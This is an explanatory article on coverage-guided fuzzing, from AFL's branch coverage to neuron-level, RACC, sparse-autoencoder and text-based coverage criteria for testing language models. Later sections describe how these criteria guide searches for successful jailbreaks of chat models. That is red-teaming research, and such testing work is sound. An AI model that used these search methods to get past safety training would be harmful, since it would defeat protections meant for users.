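# Coverage-guided fuzzing of language models with deterministic decoding

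## What is coverage-guided fuzzing, and what changes when the target is a language model?

Coverage-guided fuzzing is an automated method of software testing. A fuzzer makes small random changes to example inputs and runs the program under test on each changed input. It keeps the inputs that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised so far, and mutates them further. Security engineers use the method mostly to find crashes in programs that read untrusted files or network data. Researchers have since applied it to language models, where the input is a prompt and a failure is a bad answer. The basic loop stays the same, but parts of it rely on properties that ordinary programs have and language models mostly lack.

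### From random characters to a feedback loop

Fuzzing started without guidance. Barton Miller listed the first fuzz project among the assignments for his graduate operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when noise on a dial-up line inserted stray characters into one author's commands and crashed standard programs. They fed randomly generated characters to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. On the six versions where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

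The study counted a utility as failing if it crashed or looped forever, and as passing if it terminated normally, whatever it had printed. An *oracle* is the rule, program or judge that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The study's oracle took very little effort to apply and required no knowledge of what any utility was for.

Random characters rarely get past the early checks in a program. An image library rejects almost every random file, so the code that handles valid images rarely runs. Mutating a valid file works better, and the choice of file matters a good deal. In an illustrative example from *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017), a mutated copy of a valid image triggers the rejection code 90% of the time, compared with 99.999% for a mutated copy of an invalid image.

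American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer from 2013, automates the search for good starting files. Zalewski (2013), in *american fuzzy lop*, describes a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. Take an input from the queue, which at the start holds the files that the user supplied.
2. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
3. Mutate it many times, for example by flipping bits, adding small integers, or deleting and inserting blocks.
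4. Run the program on each mutant and record which branches executed.
5. Add a mutant to the queue if it caused a branch transition that no earlier input had caused.
6. Save any mutant that crashed the program or ran past the time limit, and return to step 1.

A *seed* is an input from which mutation starts, and the *corpus* (AFL's queue) is the growing set of inputs that the fuzzer keeps for further mutation. A *campaign* is one complete fuzzing run with a fixed target, budget, set of mutators and stopping rule. The *coverage criterion* is the rule for calculating how much of the target a set of test inputs has exercised.

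AFL's criterion is a form of branch coverage. Before fuzzing starts, a special compiler adds a few instructions at each branch point to count the program's moves from one basic block to the next. A basic block is a stretch of code that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the end. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a University of Wisconsin teaching chapter on AFL's open-source successor, gives the example of a run through the blocks A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. The run is recorded as a short table: A to B three times, B to C three times, C to A twice, C to D once and D to E once. The table stays about the same size however long the program runs.

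According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the fuzzer keeps a mutant if its run produces a transition that no earlier run produced, or if a transition's count moves into a new range. Running a block twice instead of the usual once moves the count into a new range, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not. The fuzzer discards all other mutants, even those that took a unique overall route through the program.

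The same documentation compares this rule with blind fuzzing on GNU patch, a tool that applies recorded edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 block transitions and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of executions. The gap narrowed when the developers started from a valid file of edits and allowed only simple sequential mutations. Blind fuzzing then reached 1,409 transitions and found no crashes, while AFL reached 2,040 and found one. These are the developers' own figures for a single program. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* that many of AFL's design choices went untested even as industry and academia adopted it.

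A fuzzer also has to set how many mutants to make from each seed, which Böhme and colleagues call the seed's *energy*. They ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in compiled files, and counted how many test inputs had followed each path. Thirty percent of the paths had only one input each, while 10% had between 1,000 and 100,000 each. Most mutants therefore repeat a path that earlier inputs have already followed.

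### Why keeping partial progress beats guessing

A program with two nested conditions is enough to show where the advantage comes from:

```
def check(s):            # s has two characters
    if s[0] == "b":
        if s[1] == "a":
            crash()
```

Suppose that each character can take 256 values. A tester who guesses both characters at random hits "ba" once in 65,536 tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from the seed "go" and replace one randomly chosen character per try with a random value. Its chance of producing "bo" is 1/2 × 1/256, or 1 in 512. The program does not crash on "bo", but "bo" meets the first condition and runs a new branch, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. From there the chance of producing "ba" is again 1 in 512. The expected total is about 1,024 tries if the fuzzer concentrates on its newest seed. Without feedback, the same mutator would start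 from "go" every time and never produce "ba", because it changes only one character per try.

The difficulties of the two conditions multiply under blind guessing but only add when the fuzzer keeps partial progress, so the gap widens quickly with depth. Böhme and colleagues use a version with four nested conditions that crashes on "bad!". Each try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the next step, and about 700 tries give an even chance of passing it, according to the SWEN90006 course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*. The four steps take 4 × 2^10 = 4,096 tries on average. Blind guessing faces 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, or roughly a million times as many. The figure of 4,096 assumes that the fuzzer allocates energy efficiently. If it makes 2^16 mutants from every seed before moving on, Böhme and colleagues calculate a total of 2^18, or about 262,000.

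*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, compares a blind fuzzer with a guided one on the four-condition program. Each generated 30,000 inputs from the seed "good". The blind fuzzer covered two statements and the guided one covered four, in almost the same time (0.34 seconds against 0.36). The guided corpus ended as "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", so the fuzzer reached the last condition but didn't get past it. It progressed more slowly than the arithmetic above suggests, partly because it applied several edits per try and gave every seed the same energy.

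The advantage also depends on how the program makes its comparison. The SWEN90006 notes rewrite the example so that the program compares all four characters with "bad!" in one operation. A partial match then no longer reaches a new branch, so a coverage-guided fuzzer does no better than a random one. Guidance helps only if inputs that get partway to the failure increase coverage.

### How a language model produces text

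A language model reads and writes *tokens*: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. The software around the network then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

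Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". The probabilities at three temperatures are:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the top token. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by zero. At that setting, software normally uses *greedy decoding*, which chooses the highest-scoring token at every step. Greedy decoding would always produce "Canberra" here.

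*Sampling* draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model would write "Sydney" in about a quarter of its answers. *Top-p* restricts sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Canberra" and "Sydney" together reach 91%, so "Melbourne" is excluded. The software rescales the remaining two to 73% and 27% before it draws.

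### What does not carry over

In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose mutations for AFL++, which fuzzes ordinary software. Fuzzing can also target the language model itself. A prompt can then serve as a seed, and a mutator can swap words or rephrase sentences where AFL flips bits. But AFL relies on code coverage to tell inputs apart, on crashes to flag failures and on replay to confirm them, and all three are difficult to apply to a language model.

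Code coverage loses most of its value when the target is a language model, because very different prompts can run almost the same code. Two prompts with the same number of tokens pass through the same layers and matrix multiplications, even if one asks for a soup recipe and the other for a forged prescription. The main difference is in the numbers the network computes. Some branches do depend on the input. The code that splits text into tokens branches on it, long prompts may call different routines from short ones, and some models send each token through a selected subset of their weights. But knowing which branches ran does little to help a tester judge whether an answer is acceptable.

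If a tester ran AFL's rule on such a target, the table of transitions would probably stop growing after a modest number of prompts. The fuzzer would then discard nearly every new mutant and blindly mutate the prompts it already had, much as it does with the single four-character comparison. The tester would also lose a way to sort failures. AFL groups crashes by their recorded transitions so that many inputs triggering the same bug aren't counted as separate bugs, but a language model's bad answers leave no comparable trace in the code.

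The tester's access to the model determines which substitutes for code coverage they can use. *White-box access* means the tester can read the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each prompt. Anyone has white-box access to a model with published weights. *Black-box access* means the tester can only send prompts and read the output text, sometimes with probabilities for a few top tokens, as with most commercial services. Software testers use the same terms to describe how much a tool relies on a program's structure, and they class AFL as grey-box because it records branches without analysing the code. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold, requires white-box access. A criterion based only on output text also works with black-box access.

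A poor criterion is also a bigger problem when the target is a language model. Lu and colleagues put the speed of AFL++ at over 3,000 executions per second, so the 4,096 tries in the "bad!" example would take less than two seconds. A language model can take several seconds to produce one long answer, so a fuzzing campaign on prompts usually gets far fewer tries.

A wrong answer from a language model does not crash the program. If the model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the software still terminates normally, so it passes by the rule that Miller and colleagues used. For ordinary programs, Zalewski described a workaround in which the tester modifies the target to abort when a sanity check fails. One such check compares the outputs of two arithmetic libraries on the same input, and another compresses and decompresses a file, then compares the result with the original. AFL then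 records any inconsistency as a crash.

Testers of language models need checks of this kind for nearly everything they care about. They can compare an answer with a known fact, ask the same question in two wordings and look for a contradiction, or have a second model judge whether the answer breaks a rule. All of these checks make mistakes, and they leave much more doubt about whether something went wrong than a fatal signal from an operating system does. Two wordings can draw the same wrong answer, and a judge can mistake a refusal for compliance, so a campaign's failure count includes the oracle's errors as well as the model's.

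The remaining difficulty is that output may vary between runs. Software testers expect a saved input to reproduce its failure. Miller and colleagues gave their generator an option to fix its random numbers so that a test could be repeated exactly, and Zalewski advised users who could not reproduce a crash to look first for a difference in memory limits. He also counted it as a bug if an image library gave different results when decoding the same file several times in a row. A language model that samples its tokens normally varies in this way. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, a tester who sees "Sydney" once and replays the prompt will see it again only about one time in four.

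Random variation also affects the feedback. If the coverage criterion depends on the generated text, a mutated prompt can look new only because the random draw differed, and the fuzzer will keep a seed that adds nothing. AFL has a modest safeguard against unstable programs. It runs each new seed several times and checks whether the path changes, as Böhme and colleagues describe. Testers of language models more often try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero.

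## What can stand in for code coverage in a language model?

Two prompts of the same length run almost the same code in a language model, so a fuzzer needs some other sign that a mutated prompt has done something new. Most substitutes use the intermediate values that the network computes while producing an answer. Some treat all of these values alike, and others first select those related to a topic such as safety. A tester who can't see inside the model has to work from the text alone.

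### The general form of a criterion

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a definition that fits nearly every criterion of the white-box kind. The tester divides the network f into a set of units U, which can be single neurons or groups of neurons. For each unit u, the tester records the values it takes over the whole test set D. A rule φ turns those values into a score, usually 1 if the unit counts as covered and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is the average score:

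coverage(f, D) = (1/|U|) × Σ φ(f(u, D)), summed over all units u in U

AFL's branch coverage has roughly this form too. Its unit is a transition between blocks, and a transition counts as covered if it occurred at least once. A fuzzer can therefore use any such criterion as AFL uses its table, keeping a mutant if it raises the criterion's value.

Neuron coverage came first, with the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017. DeepGauge added several finer criteria in 2018, including the k-multisection, boundary, strong-activation and top-k coverage described below. TensorFuzz (2019) brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TensorFuzz's measure as the diversity of activation values sorted into buckets. Researchers developed nearly all of these criteria on image classifiers. Ren and colleagues know of only two earlier attempts on text, both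 with older, simpler kinds of network.

### Criteria for single neurons

A neuron, for this purpose, is one number among the network's intermediate results, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Write a_n(x) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and m for the number of neurons. *Neuron coverage* (NC) with threshold t is

NC = (number of neurons with a_n(x) > t for at least one x in D) / m

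Suppose a network has four neurons. Prompt A activates them at (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) and prompt B at (0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1). At a threshold of 0.5, prompt A covers the first and third neurons, or 50%. Prompt B covers the second and third, so adding it brings the total to 75%. At a threshold of 0.75, A covers only the first neuron and B only the second, so adding B raises coverage from 25% to 50%. A fuzzer would keep B in both cases because it increases coverage.

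NC records only whether a neuron ever passed the threshold. *K-multisection neuron coverage* (KMNC) also records how strongly it fired. The tester runs a reference set, normally the training data, and notes each neuron's lowest and highest activation. The range between them is then divided into k equal sections:

KMNC = (number of sections that at least one test input hits) / (k × m)

Activations outside the reference range hit no section. *Neuron boundary coverage* (NBC) counts exactly those, on the theory that unfamiliar activations are where faults are likely to be. *Strong neuron activation coverage* (SNAC) looks only at the upper side:

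NBC = (neurons pushed above their highest reference value + neurons pushed below their lowest) / (2 × m)

SNAC = (neurons pushed above their highest reference value) / m

### Criteria for groups of neurons

*Top-k neuron coverage* (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test input. A variant, top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), counts the different sets of top-k neurons that the test inputs have produced.

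The layer-wise criterion NLC measures how neurons vary together. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise and fall together over the test set, negative if one rises as the other falls, and near zero if they are unrelated or barely move. NLC adds up the absolute values:

NLC = Σ over layers of Σ |cov(n_i, n_j)|, summed over all pairs of neurons in the layer

NLC has no fixed maximum, and its scale depends on the implementation. Ren and colleagues report values around 0.18 for Llama-2, while Wei and colleagues report values in the thousands for the same family of models.

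*Causality-aware coverage* (CC) measures coverage of the connections between neurons. The set E contains an edge for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers where the architecture allows one to influence the other. For each edge, the tester checks statistically whether the two neurons depend on each other over the test set in a way that no other neurons account for. The edges that pass form the set Ê, and CC = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|. Because the check needs many inputs at once, it is awkward for a fuzzer that has to judge each new mutant.

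The toy network shows how much these criteria can disagree. Suppose every neuron's reference range runs from 0.15 to 0.85, and a third prompt, C, lies exactly halfway between A and B, at (0.55, 0.45, 0.65, 0.15).

| Criterion | A | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| KMNC, two sections | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| NBC | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
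| SNAC | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| NLC | 0 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

A fuzzer would keep C under KMNC and TKNC and discard it under the rest. Adding C even lowers NLC, because a prompt close to the average makes the set less spread out. Ren and colleagues saw the same effect on real models. On Llama-2, adding 5,000 altered inputs to a test set of 5,000 lowered NLC from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. A variant called NLC+ skips any input that would lower the value, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

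### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Researchers must decide which values to count as neurons in a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, whereas the neurons in an image classifier are fairly obvious. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module lets each token's representation draw on those of other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count four sets of values per block as neurons: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the same outputs after a further matrix multiplication, the intermediate values of the feed-forward network, and its final output. They leave out the queries, keys and values, the intermediate numbers from which the attention module computes its output.

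By this definition LLaMA-7B has about 745,000 neurons. It has 32 blocks, each 4,096 numbers wide with 11,008 intermediate values in the feed-forward network.

Every neuron also takes a separate value at each token, so a 50-token prompt produces 50 activations per neuron, but the criteria are defined for only one. Ren and colleagues average over the tokens, much as testers of image classifiers pool a neuron's values over all positions in a picture. They argue that averaging reduces noise and gives a stable summary of the prompt.

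Averaging a neuron's activation over tokens can hide a spike. If a neuron sits at 0.1 on 49 tokens and jumps to 6 on one other, its average is about 0.22, so it counts as inactive under a threshold of 0.25. A single unusual word can trigger a rare behaviour, and a fuzzer using averages might discard the prompt that contained it. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the maximum over tokens, in a criterion built on learned features. The maximum would preserve the spike, but it would also favour long prompts, since each extra token is another chance to pass the threshold, and coverage would fill up sooner.

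### Memory and computation

Every criterion requires the tester to run the model once on each test input, but the additional computing resources needed vary widely. The table follows the analysis by Ren and colleagues. S is the number of test inputs, R the number of reference inputs, m the number of neurons in the network and n_i the number in layer i. The entries show growth rates rather than exact counts.

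| Criterion | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| NC | m | S × m |
| KMNC | (2 + k) × m | S × k × m + R × m |
| NBC | 3 × m | 2 × S × m + R × m |
| SNAC | 3 × m | S × m + R × m |
| TKNC | m | S × Σ n_i log n_i |
| NLC | Σ n_i² | S × Σ n_i(n_i + 1)/2 + S × m |
| CC | Σ n_i² over the chosen layers | as for NLC over the chosen layers, plus a test for every edge |

For LLaMA-7B, NC needs one bit per neuron, or about 93 kilobytes. NLC needs one covariance for each pair of neurons in the same layer. If each of the four sets of values in a block counts as a layer, NLC needs about 5.5 billion numbers, or 22 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Ren and colleagues limit CC to three layers. They left out two older criteria because the resources required grow exponentially. One counts combinations of neurons within a layer, and the other counts paths through successive layers.

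The R × m term is a problem for KMNC, NBC and SNAC. Wei and colleagues consider all three unworkable for large language models because testers can't run a model over its entire training data to find each neuron's range. A smaller reference set avoids this problem, and Ren and colleagues computed these criteria on a 7-billion-parameter model. They describe the set's size as an empirical choice.

### Saturation

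A coverage criterion stops guiding a fuzzer once it reaches its maximum, because no mutant can raise it further. Ren and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary, correctly classified test inputs to measure coverage on several models, including BERT (a 2018 text-classification model with 110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion).

| Criterion | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
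| NC, threshold 0.25 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |
| KMNC, 10 sections | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 93.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| CC | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

A campaign on BERT that started from these inputs with a threshold of 0.25 would have nothing left to cover, so the fuzzer would discard every mutant. Even 2,500 inputs from a single category covered 99.9% of BERT's neurons at that threshold.

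The problem, which Ren and colleagues connect with BERT's small size, also occurs in larger models. Wei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their starting set of harmful prompts already covered at least 99% of the neurons in all three. Raising the threshold or the number of sections leaves more room for coverage to grow. The right setting varies by model, though. A threshold of 0.5 leaves 40% of Llama-2's neurons uncovered but almost none of BERT's.

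NBC and SNAC stayed well below their maximum, at 45% to 50% for the same 5,000 inputs. Much of that figure may reflect how many inputs the testers used. If the test and reference inputs come from the same source, each input is equally likely to produce a given neuron's highest activation. The probability that one of the S test inputs produces it, rather than one of the R reference inputs, is S/(S + R). Assuming 5,000 of each, that is one half, whatever the tests contain. Ren and colleagues then added 5,000 inputs altered to cause errors. For 10,000 test inputs, the formula gives two thirds, and NBC and SNAC rose to between 62% and 70%. The close match could be partly luck, because the size of the reference set is assumed and the formula requires independent inputs, which altered copies are not. A rise in either criterion is still weak evidence that the new inputs are unusual in any interesting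 way.

### Neuron coverage responds to any kind of novelty

Coverage depends on the variety of the inputs as well as their number. Ren and colleagues built test sets with little variety by making many slightly altered copies of a small group of inputs. On Llama-2, NBC dropped from 45% for the original set to 26% for a set of the same size made of such copies. The researchers predicted that coverage would rank three sets by their variety, and it did in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on text-generation tasks. NLC and NLC+ accounted for many of the exceptions.

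So most of these criteria can distinguish a varied test set from a repetitive one, but a tester looking for failures needs more than that. In the same study, harmless typos and word changes raised NBC on decoder-only models, the type that chat systems use, by 21.6 percentage points, while changes that made the model give a wrong answer raised it by 22.1 points. Later experiments in the paper address whether such a small difference is enough to help a fuzzer find failures. Wei and colleagues conclude that a criterion for safety testing should ignore most of what neurons do.

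### RACC: coverage of safety concepts

RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria) builds on research that found directions in a model's activations corresponding to concepts, including harmful ones. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts differ mainly along a few dozen directions in that space, a tester can measure coverage along those directions instead of measuring it for each neuron.

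The method has four steps:

1. Assemble a *calibration set* of harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues use 100, spread evenly over the categories of a safety benchmark.
2. Run the model on each prompt x and record the hidden state h(x) at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the average hidden state μ0 and apply principal component analysis. This standard technique finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keep the first 64 directions, v_1 to v_64.
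4. For each test prompt x, compute how far it lies along each direction: f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ0). This is the prompt's *concept activation* for direction j.

The directions have no labels, but some can be interpreted from their highest-scoring prompts. For one direction in the chat model Vicuna, these included requests for instructions on making a crossbow and a spear. For another, they concerned fake news and manipulated reviews. Wei and colleagues show five such examples from the first ten directions. Later directions may be less meaningful, since 64 directions from 100 prompts is fewer than two prompts per direction.

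Six criteria then measure coverage from concept activations. Three treat each direction separately and are modelled on NC, TKNC and KMNC. The other three consider combinations of directions. For two of these, the tester groups the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their concept activations and records the centre of each cluster.

| Criterion | Unit | The unit counts as covered if some test prompt ... | Default |
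|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage (SFC) | direction j | has f_j(x) > ε | ε = 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage (TKFC) | direction j | has j among its k strongest directions | k = 2 |
| Feature intensity coverage (FIC) | one of K intervals of f_j | has f_j(x) in that interval | K = 10 |
| Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) | cluster | lies nearest to that cluster's centre | 32 clusters |
| Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) | pair of directions i, j | has f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε | ε = 2.5 |
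| Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) | cluster | lies nearest to that centre but more than δ away | δ = 8 |

Each criterion is the fraction of units covered. With 64 directions, SFC and TKFC each have 64 units, FIC has 640 and PCC has 2,016. Wei and colleagues compute all six criteria at layers 15 to 18 of 32 and average over those four layers.

Wei and colleagues call the concept activation a magnitude, but their formula keeps the sign, so it is unclear whether the sign counts. Principal component analysis leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so v_j and −v_j are equally valid. If the software follows the formula, a prompt far out on the negative side of a direction doesn't count as covering it under SFC or PCC, only because of the arbitrary choice of sign.

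#### What the tests found

Wei and colleagues set three requirements for a safety criterion. Rewording a harmful prompt should add almost no coverage. Harmless prompts should also add almost none. Successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get the model to produce harmful content it should have refused, should add more coverage than other harmful prompts.

To check these, they took a fixed set of harmful prompts from a benchmark and added one kind of prompt at a time. They did this with two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, and three open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. For comparison, they also computed five neuron-level criteria, including NC, TKNC and NLC. The table gives the average percentage change in the RACC criteria and in the neuron criteria.

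| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The row for harmless prompts shows the clearest contrast. A fuzzer guided by the neuron criteria would have filled its corpus with ordinary instructions, because those were the inputs least like the ones it already had, whereas the harmless prompts hardly changed RACC. The same contrast appeared on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, where harmless prompts from the same source raised the neuron average by 29.4% on SorryBench and RACC by 0.1%. Part of RACC's advantage comes from how it is built. Its directions are the ones along which benchmark prompts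 differ, and the test prompts came from the same benchmark as the calibration set, while the harmless prompts did not.

RACC also increased with the variety of harm in a test set. Wei and colleagues built sets of 100 prompts that covered two, five or ten categories of harm. Going from two categories to ten raised average RACC coverage by 52% and average neuron coverage by 1%.

Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of reworded and harmless ones, then ranked batches by how much coverage each would add. Halfway through the ranking on SorryBench, the ratio of useful prompts was 0.70 for RACC and 0.25 for the neuron criteria. Choosing at random would give about 0.5, so ranking by neuron coverage did worse than chance. In another test, 70% of the prompts were failed jailbreak attempts. The top half of the batches contained an average of 110 successful attacks when ranked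 by RACC and 89 when ranked by the neuron criteria, but the paper gives no random ordering for comparison. Both tests ranked existing prompts, and the paper includes no test of RACC for deciding which mutants a fuzzer keeps.

#### Where RACC is weak

The evidence for the third requirement, sensitivity to jailbreaks, is thin. In the averages above, successful jailbreaks added more coverage than other harmful prompts did, but on Vicuna with SorryBench the two were practically equal, at 7.63% and 7.62%. When Wei and colleagues varied the thresholds and other settings on Vicuna, jailbreaks mostly added less coverage than other harmful prompts, although the paper reports that the gain from jailbreaks was consistently and substantially larger across all settings. With ε = 8, for instance, SFC on SorryBench rose by 38% after they added more harmful prompts and by 3% after they added successful jailbreaks.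 CBC was the main exception on that benchmark.

The results also vary between runs. Wei and colleagues report results for Vicuna on SorryBench at default settings three times, once in the main comparison and twice as the baseline for other experiments. Reworded prompts raised the RACC average by 1.3%, 2.8% and 6.4%, and harmless prompts raised it by 1.0%, 0.2% and 5.0%. Differences of a few percentage points between kinds of prompt therefore mean little on a single model.

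SFC and PCC also saturated on Qwen, where the starting set already covered 99% to 100% of their units, so neither could distinguish one addition from another. A fixed threshold is the likely cause, since activations are larger in some models than in others. A version called AdaRACC derives its settings from the calibration set, for example by placing ε at the 90th percentile of activation sizes, but Wei and colleagues report it only for Vicuna. TKFC had the opposite problem with k = 1, staying at 1/64 for every test set because the same direction was strongest on every prompt.

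Some prompts that add a lot of coverage are harmless. In one case study, the prompt that most increased PCC asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It exceeded the threshold on 24 directions at once, which covered 276 pairs. A criterion that responds to a prompt's topic can't easily distinguish a question about a crime from a request for help with one.

For fuzzing, RACC's most serious limit is its calibration set. When Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm, prompts from two other categories produced 25% lower coverage than prompts from the calibrated ones. They rightly present this as evidence that RACC measures what it is supposed to. But a fuzzer guided by RACC would also tend to pass over kinds of harm that the tester had not thought to include in the calibration set. Ten calibration prompts were too few to give a usable signal, and results improved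 as the number grew to 100.

RACC requires access to hidden states, so it doesn't work with most commercial services. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, likely far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* provides a longer list of concepts without relying on a hundred hand-picked prompts. It is a small network that converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild x. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, z = ReLU(xW), where W is a matrix of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values in z, so the network learns to describe each hidden state with few nonzero entries. The entries of z are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable topic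 or style.

Li and colleagues define *feature activation coverage* (FAC) with these features. A feature counts as active on a text if its highest value over the tokens exceeds a threshold δ. A language model first selects the set F of features that matter for the task. The tester also needs an anchor set, a large collection of relevant texts:

FAC = (features in F that the new texts activate) / (features in F that the anchor set activates)

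FAC was built to make training data more varied, not to test models. It correlated strongly with how well models performed after training on the data (r = 0.95). That correlation does not measure how many failures a set of prompts would uncover.

FAC produces a list of missing features, each described in words. Li and colleagues gave those descriptions to a language model, asked it for texts that would activate the missing features, and kept the texts that did. A fuzzer could use the same method to generate prompts aimed at a particular gap. AFL has no equivalent, because it finds a new branch only when a mutation happens to reach one.

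A feature can respond to a wider mix of subjects than its description suggests. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) describes a single feature that was active on texts about fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. If a prompt about alarm clocks covers that feature, the fuzzer has no reason to try the other subjects. The tester also needs a trained autoencoder for the model, and the choice of F and of the anchor set again limits coverage to what someone considered relevant.

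### Criteria that need only text

With black-box access, the tester must compare prompts or answers as text. The simplest measures count words. Distinct-n, for example, is the share of word sequences of length n that are unique within a collection. A fuzzer could apply it to answers and keep any prompt whose answer contains many new word pairs, but it would then keep many paraphrases. Li and colleagues raise a related objection, that text-based measures of training data respond to differences in wording that often don't matter for the task.

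*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a test suite covers the requirements in a prompt from which a language model has written a program. One example prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. A test suite with no case where n is greater than m leaves the last requirement uncovered. Despite the paper's title, the score is not a black-box coverage criterion for the language model, because it doesn't measure how much of the model the tests have exercised.

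Embeddings reflect meaning more closely than word counts do. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually end up close together. A tester can embed a reference collection of answers, group them into M clusters, and define coverage as the share of clusters that contain at least one answer from the campaign. RACC calculates cluster coverage the same way, but uses the target's hidden states instead of an outside model's embeddings. Alternatively, the fuzzer can keep a prompt if its answer is further than a set distance from every earlier answer. This avoids the saturation that can occur with a fixed number of clusters, but the results depend heavily on the chosen distance.

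Both versions can miss differences in meaning that the embedding model doesn't capture. "The transfer has gone through" and "The transfer has not gone through" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. If the second statement is true and the model produces the first, the fuzzer could treat a serious failure as a repeat of an earlier answer. Li and colleagues got better results when they used sparse-autoencoder features, rather than clusters of dense embeddings, to guide the generation of training data.

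*Quality-diversity search*, a family of methods from evolutionary computing, lets the tester specify directly which differences matter. It divides the possible results into cells and keeps an archive of the best candidate found for each cell. For a language model, the cells could represent types of answer. Five kinds of harmful content and four formats (instructions, story, dialogue and code) would make 20 cells. A judge, usually another language model, assigns each answer to a cell and scores how harmful it is. The fuzzer keeps a prompt if its answer falls in an empty cell or scores higher than the answer from the prompt already there. Coverage is the share of cells filled. Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in Rainbow Teaming, a method for generating varied adversarial prompts, but they sorted the prompts instead of the answers, by risk category and attack style.

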